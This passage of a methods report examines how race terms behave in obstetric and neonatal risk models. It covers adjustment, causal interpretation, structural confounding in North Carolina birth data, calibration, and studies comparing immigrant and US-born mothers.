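In the example, belonging to the second group halves a woman's odds whatever her obstetric history, but the odds ratio for all women together is 0.58. Adding history to the model would therefore change the race coefficient from −0.54 to −0.69, although history explains none of the difference between the groups. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, warn that a change in an odds ratio after adjustment is not by itself evidence that the adjustment removed confounding. For the same reason, one model may have a larger race coefficient than another simply because it has better predictors. Comparing the average difference in predicted risk between the groups avoids this problem, because that difference is 12.4 points with or without history.

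### Correlated inputs make coefficients unstable

If Black women in a dataset mostly live in poor neighborhoods and White women mostly in rich ones, the regression can separate race from neighborhood only by using the women who don't fit that pattern. When there are few of them, a handful of unusual pregnancies can shift much of the coefficient from one input to the other. In a linear model, the variance of the race coefficient grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in race that the other inputs predict. With an R² of 0.8, the variance is five times as large as it would be if race were unrelated to the other inputs, and the margin of error is more than twice as wide. If every woman fits the pattern, the problem is called structural confounding, and a larger sample of the same kind can't fix it.

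A model's predictions can remain stable even when its coefficients change a lot from sample to sample. If the model fitted to one sample puts more weight on race and the model fitted to another puts more on neighborhood, a Black woman in a poor neighborhood may get almost the same estimate from both. Good predictions are therefore no evidence that a model has correctly estimated how much each variable contributes to risk.

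Even stable coefficients can mislead if readers take each one as the full effect of its input. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* explains that when a model includes several overlapping measures, each coefficient reflects only what is unique to its own measure. Their overlap still affects the predictions, but no single coefficient captures it. If income, education and neighborhood all reflect the same underlying disadvantage, each coefficient can look small even though that disadvantage matters a great deal.

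Epidemiologists call a broader version of this mistake the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table where papers usually list their adjusted results. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo explain that one set of adjustments can't suit every variable in the table, because a variable that needs adjusting for in one comparison may be part of the effect in another.

### Feature importance has the same problem

Many machine-learning models have no simple coefficients, so developers often report feature-importance scores instead. One popular score, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a prediction, software adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the estimate, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

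In the late-care example, the average risk across both groups is 10%. A model that uses only race gives a woman in group A an estimate of 12%, so race gets a Shapley value of +2 percentage points. Now suppose the model also uses late care and correctly gives race no weight. If the woman started care late, her estimate is 16%. Software can calculate her Shapley values in two common ways.

One way to divide a model's estimate among its inputs is to add them one at a time, filling in those not yet added with values typical of similar women. In this example, the formula uses late care but ignores race. If race is added first, the estimate rises from 10% to 12% because women in group A often start care late. Late care then adds 4 points. If late care is added first, it adds 6 points and race adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, race gets 1 point and late care gets 5. The other way fills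 in missing inputs from the whole population, regardless of what is already known about the woman, and gives race 0 points and late care 6.

The same woman's race can therefore count for 2 points, 1 point or nothing, depending on the model's inputs and the version of the score, although race has no effect of its own in this example. Shapley values describe how a model produces its estimates, so they can't attribute any part of an estimate to late care if the developers never recorded it.

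### What a race coefficient can mean as a causal estimate

A confounder is a cause of both the exposure and the outcome, and adjusting for it removes a misleading association. A mediator lies on the path from the exposure to the outcome, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect. A woman's income at 30 is a mediator, because discrimination can have affected it but it can't have caused her race. Family income at her birth is harder to classify, and Nuru-Jeter and colleagues note that it can act as a confounder because it reflects history from before she was born.

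Researchers often adjust for race or socioeconomic position without giving a reason. Of 836 studies that the *American Journal of Epidemiology* published between 2013 and 2016, 515 adjusted for one or both, and only about a third of those explained why.

The statistician Tyler VanderWeele and the epidemiologist Whitney Robinson suggested interpreting the results by asking what would happen to a racial disparity if the groups had the same distribution of some other characteristic (*On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, working paper 2013, journal article 2014). This question doesn't require imagining a change in a person's race.

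Suppose, with invented numbers, that a risk is 4 percentage points higher among Black women than among White women. The gap falls to 3 points after adjustment for childhood circumstances, and to 1 point after further adjustment for adult circumstances. On one interpretation, the 3 points are the disparity that would remain if Black and White women had grown up in equally good circumstances, and equalizing adult circumstances as well would remove 2 of those points. VanderWeele (2016) calls this subtraction the difference method. In this method, the indirect effect is the coefficient without the mediator minus the coefficient with it, and the direct effect is the coefficient with the mediator included.

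The first step requires that no unmeasured cause affects both childhood circumstances and the outcome, after adjustment for the other inputs. The second requires the same for adult circumstances, and an unrecorded childhood illness that reduced both a woman's earnings and her later health would violate this requirement. Both steps also need accurate measurements and enough comparable women in each group. Simple subtraction also assumes that better circumstances help both groups equally, which is doubtful for preeclampsia in the United States, where higher income appears to protect White women more than Black women.

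*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022) gives a formula for the error that an unmeasured cause would produce in a linear model. The error equals the cause's effect on the outcome, multiplied by its association with the mediator and by the racial difference in the mediator. In the late-care example, suppose that unstable housing raises the risk by 15 percentage points and, within each racial group, is 40 points more common among women who start care late. With a 40-point racial difference in late care, the error is 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 2.4 points. Equalizing the timing of care would remove only 1.6 points of the 4-point gap, even though adjusting for timing reduces the race coefficient to zero.

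VanderWeele and Robinson also consider a stronger reading, in which the coefficient is the joint effect of skin color, parents' skin color, genetic background and cultural context. This reading requires assuming that all of these could in principle be changed, and controlling for everything that confounds their effect. No prediction model in maternity or newborn care comes close to meeting these requirements. They also warn that studying a selected population can complicate any of these readings. The VBAC data included only women who attempted labor, and the data for the day-28 lung disease formula included only infants who had survived that long.

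### Objections to the causal readings

Krieger and Davey Smith (2016), in *The tale wagged by the DAG* (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of assumed causes and effects), object that this approach starts at the wrong level. They include VanderWeele and Robinson's paper among works that treat race as a fixed attribute, and argue that the relevant comparison is between a society with racism and one without it. They cite studies finding that the end of legal segregation in the American South narrowed the gap in mortality between Black and White infants, beyond the improvements linked to antipoverty and health programs of the same period.

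This criticism is only partly fair. The weaker readings don't involve changing anyone's race, and VanderWeele and Robinson stated in *Rejoinder* (2014) that avoiding such a change was one purpose of their paper. But Krieger and Davey Smith are right that equalizing one factor, such as income, is a much narrower change than ending discrimination, because discrimination affects health in many ways. A small estimated benefit from equalizing income therefore doesn't imply that racism has little effect on health.

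Others object to the idea that only things people can change count as causes. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* calls this principle a dogma that has discouraged researchers from describing race or sex as a cause. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* points to experiments that avoid the dispute by changing the race recorded on a job application or a fictitious patient's file. Such experiments measure how people respond to a recorded race. The tests that changed only the race entry in the lung disease estimator similarly measured how a formula's output changed.

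### Explaining a disparity does not make it harmless

Race can still matter when adjusting for other variables makes its coefficient smaller. *Types of predictor variables*, part of an online statistics textbook, gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Yehia and colleagues adjusted for several patient characteristics and concluded that race was not associated with mortality. Katikireddi and colleagues replied that some of these characteristics were part of how race affected mortality, so adjusting for them removed the effect the analysis was meant to measure.

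The late-care example has the same structure. Adjusting for late care reduces the race coefficient to zero, but 120 women in group A still have the outcome, compared with 80 in group B. The adjustment suggests where to intervene. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* describes a real case in emergency surgery, where adjusting for the hospital substantially reduced the estimated difference between Black and White patients. The finding pointed to hospital quality as a source of the disparity.

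A mediator can be the product of unfair treatment. In *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH’s selection of proposals*, Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026) studied which grant applications reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health chose to discuss. Reviewers discussed 56.4% of applications from White researchers and 43.9% of those from Black researchers, and equalizing the preliminary scores would have removed the gap. But reviewers also gave those scores, so this result can't show that the process was fair. Prakash and colleagues recommend looking for the causes of the difference in scores. Arrested labor, a mediator in the VBAC calculator, may also be partly the product of unfair treatment.

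Adjusting for a mediator can reverse an association. Among infants with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked have often had lower mortality than those whose mothers didn't, although smoking harms infants. One possible explanation, which Krieger and Davey Smith discuss, is that infants who are small for other reasons had much worse problems during development. If so, comparing infants of the same weight makes smoking look protective.

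Something similar could have affected the race term in the 2011 lung disease estimator, which compared infants of the same gestational age and birth weight. If White infants born at 25 weeks had more often been born early because of a condition that also damaged their lungs, Black infants born at 25 weeks would have had less lung disease. This is speculation, but it could also produce a negative coefficient for Black infants without any inherited biological difference between the groups.

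### A proxy can still improve a prediction

A model can predict an outcome without explaining it. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo stress that researchers should judge a prediction model by its performance, including on new patients, and that a causal claim needs a different kind of study. By that standard, race can be a useful predictor even in the late-care example, where it has no effect of its own.

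If a clinic has no record of when its patients started care, a model without race would give all 2,000 women an estimate of 10%. Adding race moves the estimate closer to the true risk for 1,400 of them, the women in group A who started late and those in group B who started early, but makes it worse for the other 600. The average squared error falls by a sixth, and the AUC rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If the clinic recorded late care and the model used it, the AUC would rise to 0.63, and race would then add nothing.

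The benefit lasts only as long as race and the missing cause stay linked in the same way. If an outreach program reduced late care in group A to 20%, the group's risk would fall to 8%, but the old model would still estimate 12%. A model based on late care would remain accurate without refitting. Developers who use race as a proxy therefore need to check calibration regularly and in each new place, as preeclampsia screening results from Rio de Janeiro suggest.

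Other inputs are proxies too. A woman's age partly stands for changes in her body that nobody measures at a prenatal visit, and developers keep it in their models because it improves the estimates. The predictive case for including race is likewise that, until clinics can measure the causes directly, leaving out a useful proxy makes estimates less accurate on average.

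## Structural confounding, where the data cannot separate race from circumstance

Researchers adjust for neighborhood to compare Black and White women who live in similar places. This works only if the records contain enough women of both groups in each kind of place. When social sorting leaves some combinations of race and neighborhood with few or no people, the result is structural confounding. *Effects of Socioeconomic and Racial Residential Segregation on Preterm Birth* (Messer, Oakes and Mason, 2010) explains that collecting more data can't overcome it, because these combinations are rare or absent in the population, not just in the sample.

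Structural confounding violates positivity, the requirement that every kind of person being compared has some chance of being in each exposure group. To estimate how a deprived neighborhood affects college graduates, researchers need data on graduates in both deprived and affluent neighborhoods. If every graduate lives in an affluent neighborhood, the records cannot show how graduates would fare elsewhere. An estimate is "on-support" if it is based on observed people like those it describes, and "off-support" if it depends on the model's assumptions alone.

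Adjusting for more characteristics can make the problem worse, because the better those characteristics predict where a woman lives, the harder it is to find a woman who shares them but lives somewhere else.

Some people use "structural confounding" more loosely, for any effect of structural racism on health data. Many of those effects are ordinary confounding. For example, *Racial residential segregation is associated with ambient air pollution exposure* measures segregation around the homes of about 380,000 people and finds dirtier air in more segregated neighborhoods after adjusting for education, race and neighborhood wealth. A study of air pollution and health could measure segregation and adjust for it. Adjustment is impossible only when people in segregated and unsegregated neighborhoods are too different in other ways to compare.

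### The North Carolina births

Messer and colleagues studied 31,715 births to Black and White women in Durham and Wake counties, North Carolina, between 1999 and 2001. They asked whether a neighborhood's deprivation and its racial composition had separate effects on preterm birth. They recorded each census tract's percentage of Black residents and its score on a deprivation index built from eight census measures of poverty, education, employment, housing and occupation. The correlation between the two was 0.75. They divided each county's tracts into quarters on both measures and counted the tracts in every combination.

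| County and share of Black residents | Least deprived quarter | Second | Third | Most deprived quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durham, lowest quarter | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Durham, second | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Durham, third | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Durham, highest quarter | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Wake, lowest quarter | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wake, second | 3 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Wake, third | 1 | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Wake, highest quarter | 0 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

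Neither county had a tract in both the least deprived quarter and the quarter with the highest share of Black residents. In Wake, a tract needed only 28% Black residents to be in that highest quarter, so even a racially mixed neighborhood with little deprivation would have qualified for both. Only one tract, in Durham, was in both the most deprived quarter and the quarter with the lowest share of Black residents.

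The researchers had expected these counties to be good places to separate the two effects. Only 15 of the 158 tracts were more than 80% Black, and the counties were neither especially rich nor especially poor. More segregated areas would probably have more empty cells in their tables.

Messer and colleagues then removed combinations that had no more than one tract, averaged fewer than 30 women per tract, or had fewer than five preterm births at any of three education levels. Of the 16 combinations in each county, 5 remained for White women and 6 for Black women in Durham, while 4 remained for White women and 8 for Black women in Wake. No combination in the least deprived quarter remained for Black women in either county.

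The education rule makes the data look thinner than they are for some purposes. Wake's wealthiest and whitest tracts had 4,310 White women and 256 preterm births, but this group failed the rule because only one of those births was to a woman who hadn't finished high school. A model could still estimate the risk for most White women there. The table's empty cells are a more basic problem because they don't result from a rule about minimum numbers.

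### How a regression fills an empty cell

The researchers also fitted the kind of model that most neighborhood studies use, a logistic regression in which each tract has its own baseline risk. They fitted it separately for each racial group in each county, using education and the tract's quartiles for deprivation and Black residents as inputs. The model produced an odds ratio for every combination of quartiles, including combinations that no tract had. Each ratio in the table compares the odds of preterm birth with the odds in the least deprived tracts with the fewest Black residents. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

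| Neighborhoods | Tracts | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake, least deprived, most Black residents | 0 | 1.1 (0.8–1.3) | 1.3 (0.7–2.5) |
| Wake, most deprived, fewest Black residents | 0 | 1.4 (1.0–1.9) | 1.5 (0.8–2.6) |
| Wake, most deprived, most Black residents | 20 | 1.5 (1.2–1.9) | 1.9 (1.2–3.3) |
| Durham, least deprived, most Black residents | 0 | 1.6 (0.9–3.0) | 1.1 (0.6–2.0) |
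| Durham, most deprived, most Black residents | 8 | 1.1 (0.7–1.8) | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) |

Messer and colleagues judged the precision of each estimate by dividing the top of its interval by the bottom. Wake had 20 poor tracts with many Black residents and no wealthy ones, yet the ratio for White women was 1.6 for both types. For Black women, it was 3.6 for the wealthy tracts and 2.8 for the poor ones. The difference was larger in Durham, where the ratios for Black women were 3.3 and 2.1, but nothing in the output would show a reader that some estimates had no data behind them.

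The model can do this because it assumes that the two neighborhood measures act independently on the log-odds, so their odds ratios multiply. For White women in Wake, the odds ratio was 1.4 for the most deprived quarter and 1.1 for the quarter with the most Black residents, and their product is the 1.5 in the table. For the least deprived tracts with the most Black residents, the model multiplies the same 1.1 by 1.0, the value for the least deprived quarter. The 1.1 and its margin of error both come from women in poorer tracts. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty about the two odds ratios but not about whether they multiply. A model with a separate term for each combination could not have estimated the empty ones.

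Borrowing information from neighboring cells is often sensible, but the estimate for an empty cell can be far off, as national data with no empty cells show. Pershad, Adams and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.1 million American births from 2023 in *The association between social vulnerability and racial disparities in preterm birth*. They grouped counties by the Social Vulnerability Index, a federal measure that combines 16 census indicators, and adjusted the preterm birth rates for characteristics such as age, weight and insurance.

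| Women | Least vulnerable quarter of counties | Most vulnerable quarter of counties |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| White | 7.8% | 8.6% |

If the rate for Black women in the least vulnerable counties were missing, a model that estimated it from the other three rates by multiplying odds ratios would give 11.2%. The actual rate is 9.8% (confidence interval 9.3% to 10.3%). For White women in the most vulnerable counties, the same method gives 9.8%, but the actual rate is 8.6%. Both estimates are too high because vulnerability was associated with a larger increase in risk for Black women than for White women, and the model doesn't include that interaction.

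### Whether rare exceptions can stand in for everyone else

*The (mis)estimation of neighborhood effects* (Oakes, 2004) had already argued that observational data could not identify independent effects of neighborhoods, and had called for randomized trials in communities. The North Carolina study quantified part of that argument, and the journal invited Daniel Westreich and Stephen Cole to comment on the study.

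Westreich and Cole's commentary, "Positivity in Practice", distinguished random violations of positivity from deterministic ones. In a random violation, a combination is possible but missing from the sample, so a large enough sample would include it. In a deterministic violation, the combination can't occur in a sample of any size. For example, a man can't have a hysterectomy. The commentary also described a trade-off in which adjusting for more confounders leaves less data to support each comparison.

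*Messer et al. Respond to "Positivity in Practice"* (Oakes, Messer and Mason, 2010) accepts the distinction but argues that social forces can be as deterministic as anatomy. Children from wealthy households are not eligible for Head Start, a preschool program for poor families, so data on them may not help to evaluate it. Oakes and colleagues also doubt that people who break a social rule can represent everyone else. Rich people who choose to live in poor areas differ from most rich people, so their health may not show what would happen to other rich people who moved there.

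This is a good reason to be cautious about causes, although the reply gives no data on how different the exceptions are. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) describes a related dilemma in studies of discrimination. Researchers can compare people of different races who are otherwise alike, or people who are typical of their groups, but no comparison can do both when the groups barely overlap. The choice can change the result. In a reanalysis of an experiment on Hispanic voters, Leavitt found a preference for Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society, but no preference when those traits were equal. Researchers using birth records cannot create missing combinations of race and neighborhood, as an experimenter can with hypothetical profiles.

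However, a prediction model will also be used for patients who are exceptions to this pattern. In the North Carolina data, 977 of the 9,833 Black women lived in the least deprived quarter of tracts, and 2,207 of the 21,882 White women lived in the most deprived quarter, about one in ten of each group. The data lacked wealthy tracts with many Black residents, but some Black women lived in wealthy tracts where most residents were White.

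The number of women in each group shrinks quickly as a model adds inputs. In Durham's least deprived quarter, about 570 Black women had 68 preterm births, enough for a rough estimate of their risk. Only 46 of the women had not finished high school, and they had six preterm births. Adding age or blood pressure would leave many combinations of inputs with no women.

### Restricting the comparison

One response to structural confounding is to drop the people who have no counterpart in the comparison group. Goin, Rudolph and colleagues (2020) did this in *Mediation of Firearm Violence and Preterm Birth by Pregnancy Complications*, a study of gun violence in California. They used machine learning to estimate each zip-code area's propensity score, the probability that an area with its poverty, segregation and other characteristics would have a high rate of shootings. They then kept only the areas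 whose scores fell within the range shared by violent and less violent areas.

The restriction left 246 areas (17.1%) and reduced the number of births from 1,815,245 to 376,564. Among those remaining births, living in a high-violence area was associated with a preterm birth rate 0.46 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.80). The unadjusted gap was 1.1 points in the full data and 0.5 points in the restricted data.

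The restricted comparison is fairer, but it covers a different population. The share of college graduates fell from 25.0% to 10.7%, and the share of White women from 27.0% to 13.9%. The most violent areas also dropped out, and the average rate of shootings in the high-violence group fell from 71.8 to 48.5 per 100,000 people a year. By the study's percentages, about five in six of the Black women who lived in high-violence areas were left out of the estimate, because there were no comparable women in less violent areas.

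Restriction can also change whether a study finds an association. *Greenness and Birth Outcomes in a Range of Pennsylvania Communities* (Casey, James and colleagues, 2016) compared mothers who lived near more vegetation with mothers who lived near less. In cities, 29% of the mothers in greener places and 18% of those in less green places had no counterpart in the other group. After removing these mothers, the study found 22% lower odds of preterm birth in greener parts of cities, an association that was not apparent before. This is weak evidence for the benefits of greenery, because the confidence interval almost reached 1 and the researchers tested four outcomes in three kinds of community.

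A very large dataset helps when a combination is rare but possible. *Social disadvantage and the black-white disparity in spontaneous preterm delivery* (Carmichael, Kan and colleagues, 2017) used 756,660 California births to estimate how the ratio of Black to White rates of spontaneous preterm birth would change if all mothers had a college degree, private insurance and a home in a tract with 2% poverty. The analysis avoided some impossible combinations, for example by not giving college degrees to mothers under 18, and kept poverty within its observed range. Under this scenario, the ratio rose by 9% for births before 32 weeks and fell by 17% for later preterm births.

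But a combination of values can be missing from the data even when each value is within its variable's observed range. Only about 1% of Black mothers lived in tracts with poverty as low as 2%, and only 14% had a college degree. Very few Black mothers had the circumstances that the scenario assigns to all of them, so the result depends heavily on the model.

Using larger areas fills the empty cells but measures people's circumstances less precisely. Pershad and colleagues repeated their analysis without counties that had fewer than 100 births in either racial group, and their results held. However, a county can contain rich and poor neighborhoods, and a Black woman in a prosperous county may live in its poorest part. Messer and colleagues warn that broader categories would probably replace structural confounding with residual confounding, which remains when a study measures circumstances too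 coarsely. The vulnerability index also includes minority population as one of its four themes, so it partly measures race.

Other researchers no longer try to separate race from the circumstances that segregation has tied to it. *Racial and Economic Segregation Over the Life Course and Incident Hypertensive Disorders* (Francis, Pearl and colleagues, 2023) used a single index of racial and economic segregation to study 45,204 Black mothers. Those who had lived in deprived neighborhoods both as children and as adults had the highest odds of high blood pressure disorders in pregnancy. *African-American Women's Early-Life Exposure to Neighborhood Mortgage Discrimination and Preterm Birth Rates* (Kim, Cavé Doi and colleagues, 2025) likewise compared African American women in Chicago with one another. These designs can show how circumstances matter among Black women, but they can't estimate how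 much of the gap with White women would remain if circumstances were equal.

*Applying mixtures methodology to analyze how exposure to structural racism* (2026) treats several forms of racism and economic disadvantage as a joint exposure, much as toxicologists study a mixture of chemicals. An increase of one quarter in Black-White structural racism was associated with birth weights 57 grams higher among White participants (95% confidence interval 13 to 102). Among Black participants, it was associated with birth weights 16 grams lower, but the interval ran from 83 grams lower to 51 grams higher. A model that gave structural racism the same effect in both groups would miss this possible difference.

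Recent studies of single exposures still have this problem. *The Association Between Neighborhood Gunshot Frequency and the Development of Preterm Birth* (James, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,675 births in Syracuse, New York. The number of gunshots differed among three districts in step with their socioeconomic differences, so comparing the districts can't show whether gunshots or poverty matter more.

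### Good calibration can hide a bad extrapolation

When a logistic regression includes a race term, the usual fitting procedure makes the average predicted risk equal the observed rate within each racial group in the development data. A developer who checks overall calibration by race on those data will therefore find perfect agreement, even if the model is wrong for every woman in a sparse cell, such as Black women in affluent areas.

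Suppose that a development set includes 1,000 Black women, 20 of whom live in prosperous counties, and that the model gives those 20 a preterm risk of 11.2% when their true risk is 9.8%. It would predict 2.2 preterm births among them when about 2.0 would occur, a difference too small to detect. Among 1,000 Black patients at a practice in a prosperous county, the model would predict 112 preterm births when about 98 would occur.

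Such errors can make using a model worse than having none. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) constructs an artificial population in which a model's predicted risks match the observed ones overall, and using it to choose whom to treat does more good than treating everybody or nobody. But following the model does worse than treating nobody among men, and worse than treating everybody among women. The example concerns sex, though the same arithmetic applies to race and neighborhood.

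The calculators for vaginal birth after cesarean, preeclampsia and lung disease don't include neighborhood, so they can't extrapolate across it in this way. Their race terms average over the neighborhoods where the Black patients in the data lived. Adding neighborhood to a model would help Black women in affluent areas only if the data included enough of them.

Sparse cells also occur among clinical inputs. The UCLA test of the old vaginal birth calculator included 31 Black women. Dividing them by obstetric history and the reason for the earlier cesarean would have left only a few in each cell.

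### A check developers can run

Developers can find these gaps before fitting a model by cross-tabulating race with each important input, and with combinations of inputs that social sorting tends to link, such as neighborhood and insurance. For each cell, they should count the patients, the outcomes, and the hospitals or neighborhoods they came from. If a cell contains 200 women who all came from one clinic, their outcomes may reflect the clinic more than the women themselves.

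When there are too many inputs for a table, a developer can predict race from all the other inputs and see where the two groups' scores overlap, as Goin and colleagues did with neighborhoods. The model extrapolates for patients outside the overlap.

Five outcomes per cell, the minimum that Messer and colleagues used, is too few to check calibration. If a cell has five preterm births, the number expected from its true risk could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 11.7. With 100 preterm births, the range is proportionally narrower, from 81 to 122. A minimum of five can identify nearly empty cells, but a cell that meets it may still have a badly wrong estimate.

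*KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical models, calls for setting the minimum cell size in advance so that developers can't choose one that hides an awkward result. In its tests on computer-generated patients, the gap in error rates was 0.51 between insurance groups and 0.70 between groups defined by both race and insurance. According to the paper, these gaps reflect how the data were generated and don't estimate real disparities. Dividing patients into more, smaller groups also tends to widen the largest gap by chance.

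Developers should publish the table with the model and mark the cells that have no data. A calculator could use the same table to warn a clinician when the model's data included few patients like the current one, or to withhold the estimate. The North Carolina results show that a confidence interval from the fitted model is not an adequate substitute.

### Prediction without causal identification

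A defender of race terms can reply that causal inference requires positivity, but that a forecast doesn't need to separate race from neighborhood.

Where data are plentiful, a model can predict risk well even if structural confounding prevents researchers from separating the effects of race and place. In Wake County's most deprived tracts with the most Black residents, 301 of 2,149 Black women (14.0%) had a preterm birth, compared with 64 of 747 White women (8.6%). A model can estimate both risks well, and predict the risk for another woman from the same tracts, without explaining why they differ.

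The reply fails for patients whose combination of race and neighborhood is rare in the development data, because their forecasts depend on how the two factors combine, and the data are too sparse to estimate that. The reply also holds only if conditions stay the same. If more Black families move to affluent suburbs, or a hospital there adopts the model, combinations that were rare in the development data become common among the patients the model is used for.

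Using a model can change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose that 1,000 women have a 10% risk of preeclampsia without treatment, and all of them take aspirin because a model flagged them. If aspirin reduces the risk by 15%, as in the pooled trials, 85 women will develop preeclampsia instead of 100. The model will appear to overestimate risk, and a developer who refitted it to these records would lower the risk estimates for the women who most needed treatment. Since preeclampsia screening flags Black women more often, the distortion could be larger for them.

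*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) proposes judging calibration against the outcome each patient would have had without treatment. The method estimates that outcome from untreated patients with similar characteristics and from each patient's probability of receiving treatment. Because this is a causal estimate, it again requires positivity. If a hospital gives aspirin to every Black woman above the threshold, it has no untreated women in that group from whom to estimate their risk without aspirin.

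## Studies that test whether the race difference is biological or social

When race and social circumstances are too closely correlated in ordinary birth records to separate their effects, researchers can study people in whom the two are less closely linked. These include Black women in the United States who grew up abroad or are doctors, and women whose DNA doesn't match the ethnicity in their records. If the gap in outcomes differs between such groups, the difference is a clue to what causes the gap.

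Most of these studies try to separate inherited differences from acquired ones. That distinction is more precise than "biological or social", because social conditions can have biological effects. Years of poverty or discrimination, for example, can raise a woman's blood pressure before she is pregnant. But inherited and acquired causes can't be fully separated if a gene variant does harm only under certain living conditions.

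### Birthplace

Women who move to the United States from Nigeria as adults give birth in the same hospitals as other Black women, but they grew up elsewhere. If inherited variants common in people of African descent caused the Black-White gap, the gap should be at least as large for immigrants like these as for African Americans, most of whom also have some European ancestors. If growing up Black in the United States caused it, the gap should be smaller for the immigrants.

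Richard David and James Collins reported in 1997 that babies born in Illinois to African-born women were closer in weight to babies of White women than to babies of US-born Black women. This result became a standard argument against a genetic explanation for the race difference in birth weight.

*Preterm Birth Risk and Maternal Nativity, Ethnicity, and Race* (Barreto, Formanowski and colleagues, 2024) examined preterm birth in a similar way but on a far larger scale, using the birth certificates of 34.5 million singleton babies born in American hospitals from 2009 to 2018.

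| Mothers | Black, born abroad | Black, born in US | White, born abroad | White, born in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preterm birth | 8.2% | 12.1% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Birth before 29 weeks | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 28.4% | 12.8% | 50.2% | 37.5% |
| Aged 19 or younger | 1.9% | 12.0% | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| Used tobacco | 0.8% | 9.4% | 3.6% | 15.2% |
| Hypertension | 7.1% | 10.4% | 3.9% | 7.4% |

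The Black preterm birth rate was 4.9 percentage points above the White rate among women born in the United States and 2.7 points above it among immigrants. The gap varies with birthplace, but more than half of it remains among immigrants.

The gap looks much smaller when the comparison group is US-born White women. Barreto and colleagues compared every group with these women and found that Black immigrants' preterm birth rate was only one point higher. But White immigrants also have a lower preterm birth rate than US-born White women, so an advantage that immigrants of both races share makes the racial gap look smaller in this comparison.

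The earliest births follow a different pattern, with birthplace hardly changing the ratio between Black and White rates. Births before 29 weeks were about 3.5 times as common among Black women as among White women when both groups were born in the US, and 3.1 times as common when both were immigrants. These births include most of the infants covered by the 2022 lung disease estimator.

The difference by birthplace matters for a prediction model whatever its cause. A model with race as its only input would give every Black woman in these data the group's average preterm risk of 11.5%, which is more than 3 percentage points too high for immigrants and slightly too low for the other Black women.

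### Selective migration

People who emigrate are often healthier and better educated than those who stay behind, which epidemiologists call the healthy migrant effect. The table shows clear signs of this, with Black immigrants more than twice as likely as US-born Black women to have a degree and less than a tenth as likely to use tobacco. If healthier women are more likely to migrate, immigrants would have fewer preterm births even if growing up in the United States did no harm.

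Black immigrants' preterm birth rate was 0.67 times that of US-born Black women, or 0.75 times after adjusting for recorded characteristics such as education, tobacco use and hypertension. These characteristics account for about a quarter of the immigrants' advantage. Some of the rest could arise because healthier women are more likely to immigrate, but birth certificates don't record a woman's health before she moved or how long ago she arrived.

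As a rough check, White immigrants can be compared with US-born White women. Their adjusted ratio was 0.85, so immigrants had a 15% lower risk than US-born women among White women and a 25% lower risk among Black women. The larger difference among Black women would point to something harmful about growing up Black in the United States if selection were equally strong in both groups, but it may not be. A visa and a ticket may be harder to get in Lagos than in Toronto, and women who overcome greater obstacles to migrate may be healthier to begin with.

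Studying immigrants' daughters would be a better test than studying the immigrants themselves. The daughters inherit their parents' genes but grow up in the new country and didn't choose to move. American birth certificates record where a mother was born but not where her own mother was born, so researchers need to link records across generations to identify immigrants' daughters.

### Birthplace and other outcomes

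The evidence on preeclampsia is thinner and less consistent. *A Critical Review on the Use of Race in Understanding Racial Disparities* (Fasanya, Hsiao and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a New York City study in which 4.6% of African American women, 3.5% of women of sub-Saharan African origin and 2.0% of White women developed preeclampsia. The gap between African and White women was 1.5 percentage points, more than half the 2.6-point gap between African American and White women. The review also describes a comparison across six industrialized countries, in which sub-Saharan African immigrants had 1.72 times the native-born majority's odds of preeclampsia, a difference that a childhood in the United States can't explain.

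In the New York data, risk also varied widely within the usual categories. Women with roots in Ivory Coast had 2.10 times the risk of White women, while women with roots in neighboring Guinea had 1.35 times the risk. Mexican women had 2.50 times the risk of White women, more than the 2.30 times for African American women. Immigrants did not always have lower risk than US-born women of the same origin, and those born in the Philippines, the Dominican Republic and Panama had higher risk.

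Immigrants had even less of an advantage in a British study. Rayment-Jones, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Ethnicity and Migration in Perinatal Inequalities*, studied 44,634 births at two maternity services in South London, where about two thirds of the Black women were born abroad. After adjustment for deprivation and medical risk, women born outside the United Kingdom had about the same risk of preterm birth as women born there (ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.01). Their risk of stillbirth or newborn death was a third higher.

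The paper's abstract reports that immigrants had a much lower risk of low birth weight, with a ratio of 0.71. This looks like a copying error, because the results table gives 1.02 for low birth weight, which is no difference, and 0.71 for preterm birth among women from high-income countries.

Compared with UK-born White women, Black immigrants had 1.13 times the risk of preterm birth, a difference that could be due to chance, but 2.22 times the risk of losing the baby. Better health at the time of migration may lower a woman's risk of an early birth but not the risks from poor care, a language barrier or starting prenatal visits late. The study didn't directly compare Black immigrants with Black women born in Britain, which would be the most useful comparison for judging the effect of growing up there.

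### Women of similar status

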